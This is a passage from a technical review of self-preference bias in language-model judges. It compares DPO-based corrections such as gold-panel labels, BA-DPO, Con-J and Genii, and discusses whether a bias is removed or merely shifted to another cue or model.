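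In a test on 100 new prompts with human preference labels, the average correlation between a judge's ratings of the ten models and the human ratings rose from 0.65 before the correction to 0.81 after it. Before the correction, the judges rated their own answers between 21% lower and 56% higher than the other judges did. Afterwards, the range was 15% lower to 4% higher. Weak judges improved the most, and some nearly caught up with the strong ones.

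Judges that were already good can lose a little accuracy. Zhang and colleagues explain this with a simplified model in which each judge's bias moves part of the way towards the average bias. Suppose three judges have biases of +6, −6 and +3, so the average is +1. Moving each halfway gives +3.5, −2.5 and +2, which reduces the total size of the biases from 15 to 8. But if the biases are +6, +3 and 0, the average is +3 and the new biases are +4.5, +3 and +1.5. The total is still 9, and the judge that had no bias now has some. In this model, moving towards the average can't increase the total, but reduces it only when some biases have opposite signs.

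A judge that agrees more with the panel after DPO has not necessarily become a better judge. Zhang and colleagues tested a variant of the method that left out the information about how closely each answer resembled the judge's own. The judges' ratings converged even more, but their correlation with human ratings fell to 0.51, which was worse than with no correction. They call this a "false consensus".

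The plain average of the ten judges had a correlation of 0.89 with the human ratings, higher than the average for the corrected judges. A developer who can afford to run the whole panel should probably use its verdicts directly. The reason to train a single judge on them is that one small model is much cheaper to run.

These correlations concern the ranking of ten models, where errors on individual prompts can cancel out. DPO learns from each preference pair separately, so a wrong label is not offset within its pair. Chen, Wang and colleagues compared their panel with human annotators on 100 AlpacaEval prompts answered by Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.1 8B. The panel gave the larger model a win rate of 66%, and the annotators gave it 63%. But they agreed on only 74 of the 100 items, or 0.43 after correcting for the agreement expected by chance. The 26 disagreements were split almost evenly between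 the two models, so they hardly affected the win rate. If the panel's verdicts had been used as DPO labels, about a quarter of them would have contradicted the human ones.

Consensus labels are safer for estimating a judge's average bias than for deciding which of its verdicts to change. Human labels could make the second use much safer at a modest cost, because they matter most where the judge and the panel disagree. The Llama experiment probably had about 50 such items, few enough for several people to judge each one, with ties allowed. The developer could keep an item in the training data as a correction if the people agreed with the panel, reverse its label if they agreed with Llama, and leave it out if they were split.

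## What the preference pairs assume

Training on a gold panel's verdicts corrects a judge only if four premises about the preference pairs hold:

1. One of the two answers really is better.
2. The data contain the judge's mistakes in both directions, including those that hurt its own answers.
3. The judge can learn about quality from the data separately from authorship.
4. The panel members share no taste that has nothing to do with quality.

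The Llama experiment gives some reason to doubt all of them.

### Pairs without a clear winner

Three models that must each answer "1" or "2" always produce a majority. Even if each model chose by tossing a coin, all three would agree on a quarter of the items on average. The consensus label doesn't show whether the vote was split or whether the models agreed by chance.

People often call a tie when they are allowed to. Four people judged each pair in MultiPref, a public collection of 10,461 comparisons between chatbot answers, and 26% of their judgements were ties. Ferrara and colleagues dropped the ties before training on the rest. Two one-sentence summaries of the same article probably differ less than two chatbot answers do, so a forced choice between them may hide even more ties.

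Barzdukas and colleagues removed some close calls by discarding items on which the order of the summaries changed a verdict. But a panel can be consistent even when the difference between two summaries is trivial. In one example, both summaries report that artists will paint five-foot models of Wallace and Gromit to raise money for a children's hospital. GPT-3.5's summary adds that some of the money will come from sponsorship, and Llama's adds that the characters have won an Oscar. The panel and Llama both chose GPT-3.5's summary. DPO initially gives that pair the same weight as one in which a summary gets a date wrong.

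Allowing a tie as a third verdict would help. In *FairJudge*, Yang and colleagues trained a judge that can answer "tie", although ties make up only 3.9% of the records they sampled for training. If the members of a gold panel could also answer "tie", that could be the chosen output whenever most of them saw no difference.

### The missing fourth cell

Barzdukas and colleagues leave undeserved self-rejection out of their list of outcomes, and they don't mention it in their description of the DPO data either. They may have included such items without naming them. If they didn't, every correction in the data moves Llama's choice from its own summary to GPT-3.5's.

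The missing group was probably not small. Llama gave its own summaries an average probability of 0.52, and the panel chose them 48% of the time. Both figures include the legitimate self-preference, so the difference of 4 points is the illegitimate self-preference minus the undeserved self-rejection. Combined with the earlier estimate that 17% of the items in the three named groups were biased, this gives roughly the following numbers for 1,000 articles:

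| | Gold label favours Llama's summary | Gold label favours GPT-3.5's summary |
|---|---|---|
| **Llama picks its own** | 370 | 150 |
| **Llama picks GPT-3.5's** | 110 | 370 |

Llama seems to have made about three mistakes against itself for every four in its own favour. This is a rough estimate, partly because 0.52 is an average probability and not a count of verdicts.

To see why the omission matters, suppose the adapter could learn only one thing, a constant that it adds to the log-odds of GPT-3.5's summary on every item. Each label for GPT-3.5 pushes the constant up and each label for Llama pushes it down, all equally hard at the start. With all four groups, 520 pairs push up and 480 push down. At a beta of 0.1, the loss is lowest when

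constant = log(520 / 480) / β = 0.8

Without the undeserved self-rejections, only 370 pairs push down, and the loss is lowest when

constant = log(520 / 370) / β = 3.4

A shift of 3.4 would reverse any verdict in which Llama chose its own summary with less than 97% probability. But DPO also flipped 8% of the verdicts in which Llama had correctly chosen GPT-3.5's summary. Those verdicts moved toward Llama's own summary, so Llama learned more than a constant shift. The training was probably also too short to produce a shift as large as 3.4.

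The omission may have helped to reduce Llama's self-preference. The DPO loss depends only on changes in the log-odds, not on their starting point. If a judge always picks its own answer but the panel favours that answer only half of the time, then with all the items in the data, half of the pairs push the judge towards its own answers and half push it away. Training then adds no constant shift in either direction, however strong the self-preference is. The judge can still learn which details the panel likes, and these may come to outweigh its starting preference, but nothing in the loss acts on that preference directly.

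Leaving out the undeserved self-rejections adds training pressure against the judge's own answers. Its strength depends on how many items are missing, which has little to do with how biased the judge is. Cross-entropy is better suited to correcting self-preference because it gives more weight to verdicts the judge gets wrong. If the judge favours its own answers too often, most of that weight falls on pairs that favour the rival, even when the data contain all four groups.

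### One rival in every pair

Every item in the Llama data pairs a Llama summary with a GPT-3.5 summary. Any feature typical of GPT-3.5's summaries, such as a common opening, is therefore a sign that Llama did not write the summary. The judge can fit a label that favors GPT-3.5 by recognizing such a feature, without learning anything about quality.

Ferrara and colleagues call a comparison cross-group if only one of the two answers has a given attribute, and same-group if both have it or neither does. Same-group comparisons give evidence about quality because the attribute cannot explain the result. If the attribute is "written by Llama", every pair in the Llama data is cross-group.

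They had the same problem with length. When they labeled the longer answer in every pair "long", 99.5% of the MultiPref comparisons were cross-group, which left almost no data on what people prefer when length is equal. They therefore called an answer long only if it had at least 1.5 times as many words as the other, which reduced the cross-group share to 59%.

The remedy for the authorship problem is to add pairs in which the judge wrote neither summary, such as GPT-3.5 against a third model. The gold panel can label these as easily as the others. Using several rival models would also be better than using one, because the judge could then no longer use traits of GPT-3.5's summaries to predict the right verdict.

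### Why votes cannot separate taste from quality

A gold panel may share a taste for, say, summaries that contain dates, and its members' errors are known to be correlated. Ferrara and colleagues designed their method, bias-adjusted DPO (BA-DPO), for biases that labellers have in common. It extends the Bradley-Terry model by giving each labeller k a bias θₖ towards a chosen attribute:

P(labeller k prefers answer 1) = σ( r₁ + θₖδ₁ − r₂ − θₖδ₂ )

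Here r is an answer's real quality, and δ is 1 if the answer has the attribute and 0 if it does not. The same steps that lead to DPO then give

loss = −log σ( u + θₖ × (δ of chosen − δ of rejected) )

where u is the quantity that plain DPO has inside the sigmoid. Training fits the biases together with the model's weights. If every bias is zero, or if both answers have the attribute, the loss is the same as in DPO.

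The bias term changes how much the model learns from each pair. At the first step, a same-group pair has the usual weight of 0.50. If θ is 1, a pair in which only one answer has the attribute has a weight of 0.27 when that answer won, because the bias term already explains part of the result, and 0.73 when it lost.

Their Theorem 3 shows that all the predicted votes stay the same if we add any number c to the quality of every answer that has the attribute and subtract c from every labeller's bias. No number of votes can therefore determine the right value of c.

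For example, suppose each panel member picks the summary with a date three times out of four when the summaries are otherwise equal. That is a preference of 1.1 in log-odds. It could come entirely from the quality the date adds, entirely from the panel's bias toward dates, or from any mix of the two. At a beta of 0.1, ideal training multiplies the judge's odds of picking the dated summary by about 59,000 if the whole preference counts as quality, and leaves them unchanged if it all counts as bias.

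Votes reveal differences between labellers if the labellers have judged enough of the same cross-group comparisons. Members of a gold panel all vote on the same items, so their individual votes could show that one member likes dates more than another does. Combining the votes into consensus labels discards this information. Even with the individual votes, a developer could not tell whether all the members like dates too much.

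The theorem allows each answer to have any quality, so it also applies to pairs of answers by two other authors. These pairs still help in practice because a judge does not learn a separate value for each answer. If it learns from other models' summaries that dates matter, it can look for dates in its own.

BA-DPO resolves the ambiguity by its starting point. The biases start at zero and have a much higher learning rate than the model's weights, so they absorb the preference that the labellers share. The trained model then shows the attribute about as often as the reference model did. This default would defeat the purpose of correcting self-preference, because if the attribute were "written by the judge", the trained judge would probably keep picking its own answers about as often as before.

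A developer can instead set a target rate. Ferrara and colleagues tried this on a model that DPO had trained to sign 96% of its answers with a woman's name. They swapped the names in the model's own answers and trained it on the resulting pairs, with a fixed offset in place of labels. The rate fell to 50%, plus or minus 7 points across three runs. Half is a reasonable target for names, but a judge has no obvious target because its own answers may deserve to win more or less than half the time. For future work, they suggest a third option, a small set of judgements from people known to be unbiased.

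### A planted bias

Ferrara and colleagues simulated the raters for their comparison of LoRA with full fine-tuning, so they knew how much of each preference was bias, which nobody knows in real data. Each of the sixty raters voted according to the answers' quality, as scored by GPT-4, plus a personal bias. The average bias was about 1.0 in log-odds for women's names and for Black-coded names. At that level, the favoured name would win about 73% of the time between two otherwise identical answers.

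The table shows the probability that a model signs with each kind of name. The BA-DPO rows are for the version with one bias per attribute, shared by all raters.

| Model | Training | Woman's name | Black-coded name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, full fine-tuning | None (reference model) | 0.498 | 0.517 |
| | DPO | 0.964 | 0.991 |
| | BA-DPO | 0.549 | 0.608 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, LoRA | None (reference model) | 0.465 | 0.521 |
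| | DPO | 0.967 | 0.986 |
| | BA-DPO | 0.492 | 0.555 |

DPO turned a moderate shared preference into a near-certain one. BA-DPO removed 81% to 95% of that shift, and a separate reward model scored its answers about as highly as DPO's once the signatures were removed. The Llama rows are the most relevant because Barzdukas and colleagues trained the same model with an adapter, the same beta and the same peak learning rate. But their run was much shorter, and their model was judging rather than writing.

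This was a favourable test, because the simulated raters voted according to the formula that BA-DPO assumes. Real raters in MultiPref preferred the longer answer in 73% of the cross-group judgements. DPO made Qwen's answers 96 tokens longer and Llama's 68 tokens longer, and BA-DPO removed about half of the increase. That may be the right amount, since a longer answer is sometimes better. A fixed length penalty removed 77% to 89% of the increase but overcorrected, so the models favoured the shorter answer.

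BA-DPO also works only on attributes that the developer declares and that a program can read from the answer. In one run, Ferrara and colleagues declared the bias towards women's names but not the bias towards Black-coded names. The probability of a Black-coded name stayed at 0.986, and the probability of a woman's name fell only to 0.836, which removed 28% of the shift. The model had concentrated on the names of Black women, so the undeclared bias kept the probability of a woman's name high.

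*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, 2026) describes the same problem more generally. Correcting one bias can push a model towards another feature that tends to accompany it. In one experiment, a length penalty shortened a model's answers but made it overconfident and less accurate on open-ended questions. A developer who worries about a gold panel's preferences can declare length or the presence of dates, but a shared preference for prose that sounds like a language model's would be much harder to declare.

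### Correct against incorrect judgements

Other developers use pairs of written judgements, in which the judge explains its choice. Ye, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning LLM-as-a-Judge for Preference Alignment*, call their method Con-J, short for contrastive judgments. They asked Qwen2-7B to judge each pair of answers eight times and used human labels to sort the judgements into correct and incorrect ones. Since the model often gave the same verdict all eight times, they also prompted it twice more, each time with a hint that a different answer was better. This always gave them a judgement in favour of each answer.

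The table shows how often the verdicts matched the human labels, in per cent.

| Judge | Creative writing | Maths | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B before training | 53.6 | 63.4 | 61.7 |
| Trained to imitate correct judgements, no DPO | 54.6 | 64.2 | 63.5 |
| Con-J without hints | 61.3 | 77.4 | 68.2 |
| Con-J | 72.4 | 85.0 | 70.1 |
| GPT-4o | 55.6 | 74.8 | 68.1 |

Training the model to imitate correct judgements barely helped. Ye and colleagues suggest that a model can reproduce the phrases common in those judgements without learning when they apply, since "answer 1 has logical errors" is right for some prompts and wrong for others. DPO pairs each correct judgement with one that is wrong for the same prompt.

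Con-J's labels come from people, so they reflect the preferences of human annotators rather than those of a model panel. Con-J also assumes that a judgement with the right verdict is better overall, although its explanation may be poor. As training went on, GPT-4o rated the explanations as more correct but less consistent with the verdicts. In one example, about soldiers building a 2,000-metre line, the judge correctly chose the answer of 475 metres a day over the answer of 700, but its explanation called the wrong answer "straightforward and accurate".

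The explanations still seem to help. Ye and colleagues lengthened the preferred answers in a set of maths problems so that the longer answer was always correct, then trained judges on them with and without explanations. On ordinary problems where the correct answer was the shorter one, the judge that wrote explanations was right 58.7% of the time, and the judge that gave only a verdict was right 47.1% of the time. A judge that replies with a single token, as Llama did, may therefore be especially likely to learn an irrelevant preference from its labels.

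### A stronger teacher

In *FairJudge*, the chosen judgement comes from a stronger teacher model and the rejected one from the current judge or a weaker model. This needs no panel, but it assumes that the teacher is right whenever the two differ. The judgements will also differ in style, so the judge can lower its loss by writing more like the teacher without judging any better.

The three training stages together raised the 8B judge's agreement with the human labels in the PandaLM test set by about seven points, but DPO contributed only about one of those points. Yang and colleagues describe DPO as the stage that removes biases towards length, formatting and answer order, but this comparison measures agreement with the labels, so it does not show whether those biases shrank.

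Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) report a more discouraging result in *J4R*. They trained a 7B judge with DPO on judgements from Llama 3.1 70B and tested it on JudgeBench, a set of hard reasoning questions. A verdict counted only if it was right in both answer orders, so guessing would score 25%. Accuracy fell from 49.1% to 46.6%, although it rose by about one point on their own, broader benchmark. Reinforcement learning on the same questions, with rewards for verdicts that matched the known answers, raised the JudgeBench score to 56.9%.

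Xu and colleagues blame the teacher because its judgements are unlike anything the judge would write and its mistakes limit what the judge can learn. Both reasons are plausible, but the comparison also changed the training algorithm, so it does not isolate the teacher's effect. One-token verdicts avoid the mismatch in style, since the panel's "2" is the same token as the judge's, but they can still pass on the teacher's mistakes.

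### DPO with an added likelihood term

Yu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Improve LLM-as-a-Judge Ability as a General Ability*, first trained Qwen2.5-32B to imitate correct judgements by GPT-4o. For DPO, they kept the items on which GPT-4o had failed to give the right verdict in both orders. The trained Qwen model wrote six judgements for each item, and the researchers sorted these by the dataset's labels. They balanced the data so that the better answer was the longer one half the time, which deals with length without a bias term.

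The finished judge scored 92.7% on RewardBench, compared with 87.7% for imitation alone and 91.8% for DPO alone, which started from the ordinary chat version of the model. The gain did not carry over to the harder questions in JudgeBench, where Xu and colleagues measured 46.9% for the same judge and 50.3% for GPT-4o.

Choosing items GPT-4o got wrong concentrates the training on hard cases, but it also raises the share of wrong labels. If 5% of the labels are wrong and GPT-4o independently errs on 13% of the items, the label is wrong in about a quarter of the cases where the two disagree. The RewardBench result suggests the labels were good enough for this purpose. A gold panel's labels may not be, given how often people sided with Llama against the panel.

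Yu and colleagues also added a second term to the loss:

total loss = DPO loss − 0.2 × log p(chosen)

For long judgements, the added term discourages DPO from lowering the probability of the chosen text along with that of the rejected text. Using it assumes that the chosen judgement is good in itself, not merely better than the rejected one. The same recipe was not tested without the term, so the term's contribution is unknown.

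The added term would be more useful in a judge with one-token verdicts, because it depends on the starting verdict. At a beta of 0.1, DPO's first push is 0.05 on every pair. The added term contributes 0.2 × (1 − p(gold verdict)), which is 0.18 if the judge gives the wrong verdict 90% probability and 0.02 if it gives the right one 90%. If a judge gives its own answer 90% probability on every item and the panel favours that answer half the time, DPO's first pushes cancel out, while the added term pushes the judge away from its own answers by an average of 0.08 per pair.

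The same property makes wrong labels more harmful. If the judge gives the right verdict with 99% probability and the panel's label is wrong, the added term pushes the judge towards the wrong verdict with a force of 0.20, four times the force from DPO itself.

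## Whether self-preference is removed or moved

A judge trained on a gold panel's verdicts may stop picking some of its worse answers while still favoring itself in other ways. Self-preference should therefore count as removed only if the judge treats its own answers like equally good answers from other models. By the evaluator-quality baseline, the excess for its own losing answers should be close to zero, since a clearly negative excess would mean that the judge now undervalues its own work. Equal treatment should also hold with rivals and tasks absent from the training data, whether or not the prompt shows who wrote each answer.

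Suppose that before training, a judge gives its own losing answers a probability of 40% and other models' losing answers 33%, an excess of 7 points. After training, both figures are 25% against the rival used in training, but they are still 40% and 33% against a new rival. Training has then removed the judge's self-preference only against the first rival.

There are four ways for a preference to move:

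| Where it goes | How it would show |
|---|---|
| To the rival in the training data | The judge overrates that rival's answers against third models |
| To the models that made the labels | The judge overrates answers by members of the gold panel |
| To another cue, such as length or style | The judge overrates answers with that cue, whoever wrote them |
| Into an untested setting | The excess returns with a new rival, a new task or author labels |

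Self-preference that survives in an untested setting hasn't strictly moved, but it looks removed to anyone who tests only the comparison used in training. No known experiment runs all four checks on a judge trained with DPO on gold verdicts, so most of the evidence here comes from related kinds of training.

### Three suspected causes

DPO trains the judge to give the right verdict on the training pairs, and it can do that without changing what caused the wrong verdicts. Researchers suspect that the causes include familiar wording, self-recognition and authorship labels.

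The familiar-wording explanation rests on Wataoka and colleagues' finding that judges overrate text that is predictable to them. In their tests, the verdicts of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 models also varied more with predictability than human votes did. For a Llama judge trained against GPT-3.5, its own wording will probably still be more predictable than anyone else's. DPO could train it to give predictability less weight, but only if that helps it match the panel on the training pairs.

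Self-recognition is harder to isolate, because models tend to label good writing as their own. St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, asked models which of two answers they had written and, separately, which was better. One set of results accounted for 61% to 89% of the variation in the other, depending on the kind of text. This correlation could arise because models favour answers they recognise as their own, or because they label answers they judge to be good as their own.

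Authorship labels can change a score even when the answer stays the same. In the experiment by Chae and colleagues, six of ten judges raised the scores of selections labelled as their own and lowered those labelled as another model's. GPT-5.5 only lowered the scores of selections labelled as another model's. In a follow-up with research proposals, the "own" label raised novelty scores by 0.24 on a ten-point scale but lowered feasibility scores by 0.12. Training a judge only on prompts that hide authorship provides no training signal for ignoring these labels.

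Chae and colleagues also argue against familiarity as a cause. A simple classifier could identify which of the ten models had made a selection with about 50% accuracy, compared with 10% by chance, so each model had a characteristic pattern of choices. Yet the judges did not favour their own selections when authorship was hidden. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the familiarity explanation concerns wording. Every selection came from the same 200 ready-made sentences, so none contained wording more typical of the judge than of the other models.

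### Did Llama's preference move to GPT-3.5?

The simplest kind of movement is a uniform shift towards the rival's answers. Such a shift can't fully explain the results of Barzdukas and colleagues, because it would flip no unbiased agreements, and DPO flipped 8% of them.

The shift could still be a large part of the effect. A shift of 1.0 in log-odds reverses every verdict in which Llama preferred its own summary with a probability below 73%. If about half of the biased verdicts were below that level, but only a tenth of those where the panel agreed with Llama's choice of its own summary were, the shift alone would produce flip rates near the reported 49% and 11%. That is plausible, since judges tend to be less sure on the items they get wrong. The 8% might then come from verdicts so close to even that almost any change to the model could reverse them. Llama's probabilities before training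 would show how close each group was.

Based on the earlier estimate of 170 biased verdicts and 415 correct ones of each kind, DPO moved about 129 verdicts to GPT-3.5's summary and 33 to Llama's. The net movement was towards GPT-3.5, mostly on items where the panel also preferred its summary.

Even a pure shift could mean either that Llama learned to mark down its own summaries or that it learned to mark up GPT-3.5's. The training data can't distinguish these explanations, because every pair contains one summary from each model, but comparisons with a third model's summaries can. The table shows how often the judge would pick the model named first in each pair if all the summaries were equally good and the judge began without a preference.

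| Pair | Llama's summaries marked down by 1.0 | GPT-3.5's marked up by 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama against GPT-3.5 | 27% | 27% |
| Llama against a third model | 27% | 50% |
| GPT-3.5 against a third model | 50% | 73% |

If Llama marked down its own summaries, it would judge them unfairly against any other model's. Marking up GPT-3.5's summaries instead would make it a poor judge for any leaderboard that includes GPT-3.5, even when Llama's own summaries aren't being ranked. The check needs no further training, only summaries from one more model and some labels for the new pairs.

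### Training a judge to claim another model's text

A little training can redirect a judge's preference. St. Amand and colleagues fine-tuned three models with a rank-32 adapter to recognise their own writing. In the version closest to ordinary judging, the model saw two answers and had to identify the one it had written by replying "1" or "2". The run took about 100 updates, with 20 passes over 80 training examples and a batch size of 16. They used ordinary supervised fine-tuning, not DPO, at ten times the peak learning rate of the Llama experiment.

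The trained models then ranked answers by several models, including their own, to 805 AlpacaEval prompts. GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, moved its own answers up by an average of 0.76 places, and Qwen 3.0 30B moved its own up by 0.45. But Llama 3.1 8B ranked its own answers lower after five of the seven kinds of training.

St. Amand and colleagues also trained models to claim text they had not written as their own. After GPT-OSS 20B was trained to claim Qwen 3.0 30B's text, it ranked Qwen's answers 1.14 places higher. After Qwen was trained to claim the text of the larger GPT-OSS 120B, it ranked that model's answers 0.33 places higher.

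These results avoid a problem with the 2024 experiments by Panickssery and colleagues, in which a model trained to answer one question with "1" or "2" might have been answering every such question the same way. Ranking many answers requires a different kind of reply, so something more general must have carried over from the training.

The results are less conclusive about self-recognition. St. Amand and colleagues reason that if preference follows authorship, redirecting recognition should redirect preference, whereas a judge that had only become better at telling styles apart would show no such change. But the training also rewarded GPT-OSS for choosing Qwen's style every time, so it could have learned that answers in this style are the right ones to choose without treating them as its own. St. Amand and colleagues also did not measure whether the rankings became less accurate.

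Under either explanation, DPO on gold labels may teach a judge to favour a model whose style usually accompanies the right reply. This effect should be much weaker in the Llama data, because the panel chose GPT-3.5's summary only about half the time. If Barzdukas and colleagues left out the undeserved self-rejections, the earlier estimates imply that GPT-3.5's summary was the right answer in 58% of the training pairs. That is still far below the 100% in the recognition experiments, but the imbalance is in the same direction.

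### Judges that favour their teacher

Small judges often learn by imitating GPT-4's judgements. In *Assistant-Guided Mitigation of Teacher Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) found that such judges also learn to favour GPT-4's answers. They call this teacher preference bias. They trained Mistral 7B on about 3,400 GPT-4 judgements, each with a verdict and a written explanation. On MT-Bench pairs with one answer from GPT-4, people preferred GPT-4's answer 62.8% of the time, and the trained judge preferred it 75.3%.

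A harder test used pairs in which GPT-4 had deliberately written a bad answer, for instance by including factual errors, and another model had written a better one. The table shows how often each judge picked the better answer. The last column gives the results after training only on items where GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 gave the same verdict.

| Judge | Trained on all items | Trained on agreed items |
|---|---|---|
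| Mistral 7B without training | 32.2% | – |
| Trained on GPT-3.5's judgements | 26.9% | 23.0% |
| Trained on GPT-4's judgements | 18.2% | 18.0% |

Keeping only the agreed items did not reduce the bias of the judge trained on GPT-4's judgements. In the last column, both teachers' verdicts are identical, so the remaining 5-point gap comes from the explanations. Liu, Li and colleagues noticed that GPT-4's explanations praised depth and extensive citations, which are common in GPT-4's own answers. The judge trained on GPT-4 was also slightly more accurate on ordinary test questions than the one trained on GPT-3.5, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have chosen the more biased judge.

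The Llama experiment is safer in two respects. Its preference pairs contain a single token and no explanation, so they couldn't transmit the panel's preferences through explanations. The panel members also wrote none of the summaries, whereas GPT-4 had judged its own answers in the data that trained Mistral. A panel member's self-preference could therefore affect Llama only if that member favored summaries resembling its own writing.

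Liu, Li and colleagues propose AGDe-Judge, a correction that adds an assistant model that doesn't share GPT-4's bias. They use DPO to train a separate model on answers that GPT-4 and the assistant both preferred, then keep only the items on which this model's implicit reward clearly separates the two answers. The assistant also checks each answer for serious flaws and rewrites GPT-4's explanation based on them. With GPT-3.5 as the assistant, the final judge picked the better answer in 39.1% of the hard pairs, up from 18.2%. On MT-Bench, its preference for GPT-4's answers fell from 75.3% to 68.7%, closing about half of the gap to the human figure. Correcting only the explanations worked better on the hard pairs than correcting only the labels.

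They then checked whether the corrected judge now favoured the assistant, GPT-3.5. People preferred GPT-3.5's answers over those of other models 68.0% of the time, and the judge did so 66.1% of the time, so the bias had not moved to GPT-3.5. The same check on the Llama judge would compare summaries by Phi-4, DeepSeek V3 or Claude 3.5 Sonnet with summaries by unrelated models. People or an independent panel would have to supply the labels, because the original panel would be judging its own members' summaries.

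### Preference leakage

A judge can also be the source of the training data for the models it judges. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained small "student" models on answers by a larger "teacher" model, then had the teacher judge them. Their score measures how much better a student does with its own teacher than with another judge. If GPT-4o gives its student a win rate of 60% and Gemini gives the same student 40%, the average is 50%, and GPT-4o's win rate is 20% above that average. They calculate this for both students in a pair and take the mean.

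For students built on Mistral 7B and trained on 30,000 answers by GPT-4o or Gemini 1.5 Flash, the score was 23.6%. It was 8.9% when the judges were GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which are closely related to the two teachers, and 2.8% when the judges came from older generations of the same families. Students of GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, however, showed almost no effect (−0.1%).

Self-recognition seems unlikely to explain the rest. The three judges correctly identified their students' answers between 30% and 53% of the time, about as well as guessing or worse. Yet a small classifier trained for this task identified which of the three students had written an answer 82% of the time, so the teachers had left clear traces. In a later test, having another model rewrite the answers in a neutral style cut the leakage score for GPT-4o and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%, while rewording them with synonyms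 and a different phrase order cut it only to 11.2%. A judge can therefore favour a familiar style even if it fails to identify that style when asked.

Li, Sun and colleagues also tried DPO. They first trained the student on human-written answers, then used the larger models only to choose between pairs of answers from an existing dataset. The leakage score was 5.2%, compared with 23.6% when the student copied the teacher's text. This is encouraging for gold labels, which also pass on only choices, not text. But the result comes from one pair of teachers, and the students were learning to write rather than to judge. They gave no margin of error, so 5.2% could be a small leak or none.

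Because of preference leakage, a test for self-preference also has to cover models related to the judge. Many models now learn from text that other models wrote, so some of these relationships may be unknown. If training removes Llama's bias towards its own summaries but not towards those of a model trained on Llama's output, a leaderboard that uses Llama as the judge still favours that model.

### From one cue to another

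A correction can also push a judge past neutral into the opposite bias. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school maths problems. For each problem, they prepared an incorrect answer and two correct ones, a concise version of about 170 words and a wordy version of about 480. An unbiased model should prefer the correct answer to the incorrect one equally often in both versions. The oldest model picked the correct answer much more often when it was wordy. Several newer models, whose developers had chosen the training data to remove a preference for length, picked it less often when it was wordy.

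The same five models also responded to the style of particular language models. Fein and colleagues measured how much more predictable an answer was to one language model than to nine others, and correlated this with the answer's reward. The correlations averaged only about 0.1 in absolute value, but for individual language models they reached 0.2 to 0.4, some positive and some negative. This matters for self-preference because a judge could respond to its own style in the same way.

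Fein and colleagues corrected length bias fairly easily. They found the direction in the model's activations that separated wordy answers from concise ones and removed it, which reduced the bias and lowered average accuracy on a standard benchmark by less than a point. They class sensitivity to a model's style among the harder biases, for which no single direction separates the bias from useful information. This is consistent with the trouble with steering vectors in the Llama experiment.

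Lamparth points out that most corrections treat a feature such as length as a single thing, although it can affect quality in several ways. Authorship has the same problem, because a judge's own answers reflect its skill as well as its habits. A correction that penalizes everything associated with the judge's authorship will also penalize that skill.

Length is unlikely to have become the new cue in the Llama experiment, because every summary had to fit within 30 words. Llama could still have come to rely on another feature, such as whether a summary includes a date or which event it mentions first. To check, researchers could edit only one feature of a summary and have Llama compare the original with the edited version, both before and after training. Both versions have the same author, so a change in Llama's verdicts would show that training had altered its response to that feature.

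### Training the answers instead of the verdicts

*Mitigating Judgment Preference Bias in Large Language Models through Group-Based Polling* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) also applies DPO to self-preference, but its method, Genii, trains judges on answers rather than verdicts. Each of three models answers the same question up to five times. A separate program turns the answers into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and measures how closely each answer matches those of the other two models. The answer with the closest match becomes the chosen output, and the one with the weakest match becomes the rejected output. All three models then train on that pair.

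This is a form of consensus labelling applied to the models' writing. The hope is that learning to write better answers will also make a model a better judge. To measure bias, Liu, Xu and colleagues took factual questions that the judge had answered wrongly and another model in the group had answered correctly, and counted how often the judge still picked its own answer. The table gives the results for two question sets, Natural Questions (NQ) and TriviaQA.

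| Judge | Trained with | NQ, before → after | TriviaQA, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma and Qwen | 7.0% → 5.1% | 4.0% → 1.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Llama and Qwen | 32.4% → 28.9% | 46.4% → 40.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Llama and Gemma | 63.5% → 52.1% | 70.1% → 49.2% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | Two larger Qwen models | 35.1% → 17.3% | 32.0% → 17.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | A smaller and a larger Qwen | 63.5% → 29.6% | 70.1% → 40.8% |
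| Qwen2.5 14B | Two smaller Qwen models | 48.2% → 38.1% | 21.4% → 31.1% |

The rate fell in eleven of these twelve comparisons. Qwen2.5 7B, also one of the most biased judges in the earlier tests, improved a great deal, and its accuracy on general judging benchmarks rose by about 3.5 points on average. Llama's figures are less informative because its TriviaQA percentages would fit just three biased verdicts out of 76 before training and one after. Its starting rate was probably low because judges could also call a tie. It picked the better answer less than half the time on several benchmarks, which suggests that it called many ties.

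The exception is the 14B model, which became almost 10 points more likely to pick its own wrong answers on TriviaQA but improved on NQ. It was the strongest in a group of closely related models, so training may have taught it mistakes that the smaller models shared. Liu, Xu and colleagues do not test this explanation, but the result shows that one round of training can reduce self-preference on one set of questions and increase it on another.

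It is also unclear how much the consensus contributed. When Liu, Xu and colleagues picked the chosen and rejected answers at random, Qwen2.5 7B's rate on NQ still fell to 53.8%, an improvement 85% as large as the full method's. On TriviaQA, random pairs produced about 60% of the full method's improvement. For Gemma, random pairs made the bias worse, so the choice of answers mattered there.

The test answers came from the models before they were trained, which may explain why random training helped. Genii changes how a model writes, so the "own" answers in the test were written by an earlier version. The trained judge may have lost its preference for that version's answers and acquired one for its new answers, but nobody tested for this. The old wrong answers did become less predictable to the trained models, as one would expect if familiarity had moved to the new answers. But this change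 was larger for Gemma than for Qwen, even though Qwen's bias fell more, so predictability can't be the only factor.

Training only the verdicts avoids this problem, because a developer can switch the adapter off while Llama writes, then test the trained judge on text that is still its own. Neither method's published results include the evaluator-quality baseline, so some of the improvement in both could come from better judgement on hard items, unrelated to authorship.

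### Settings outside the training data

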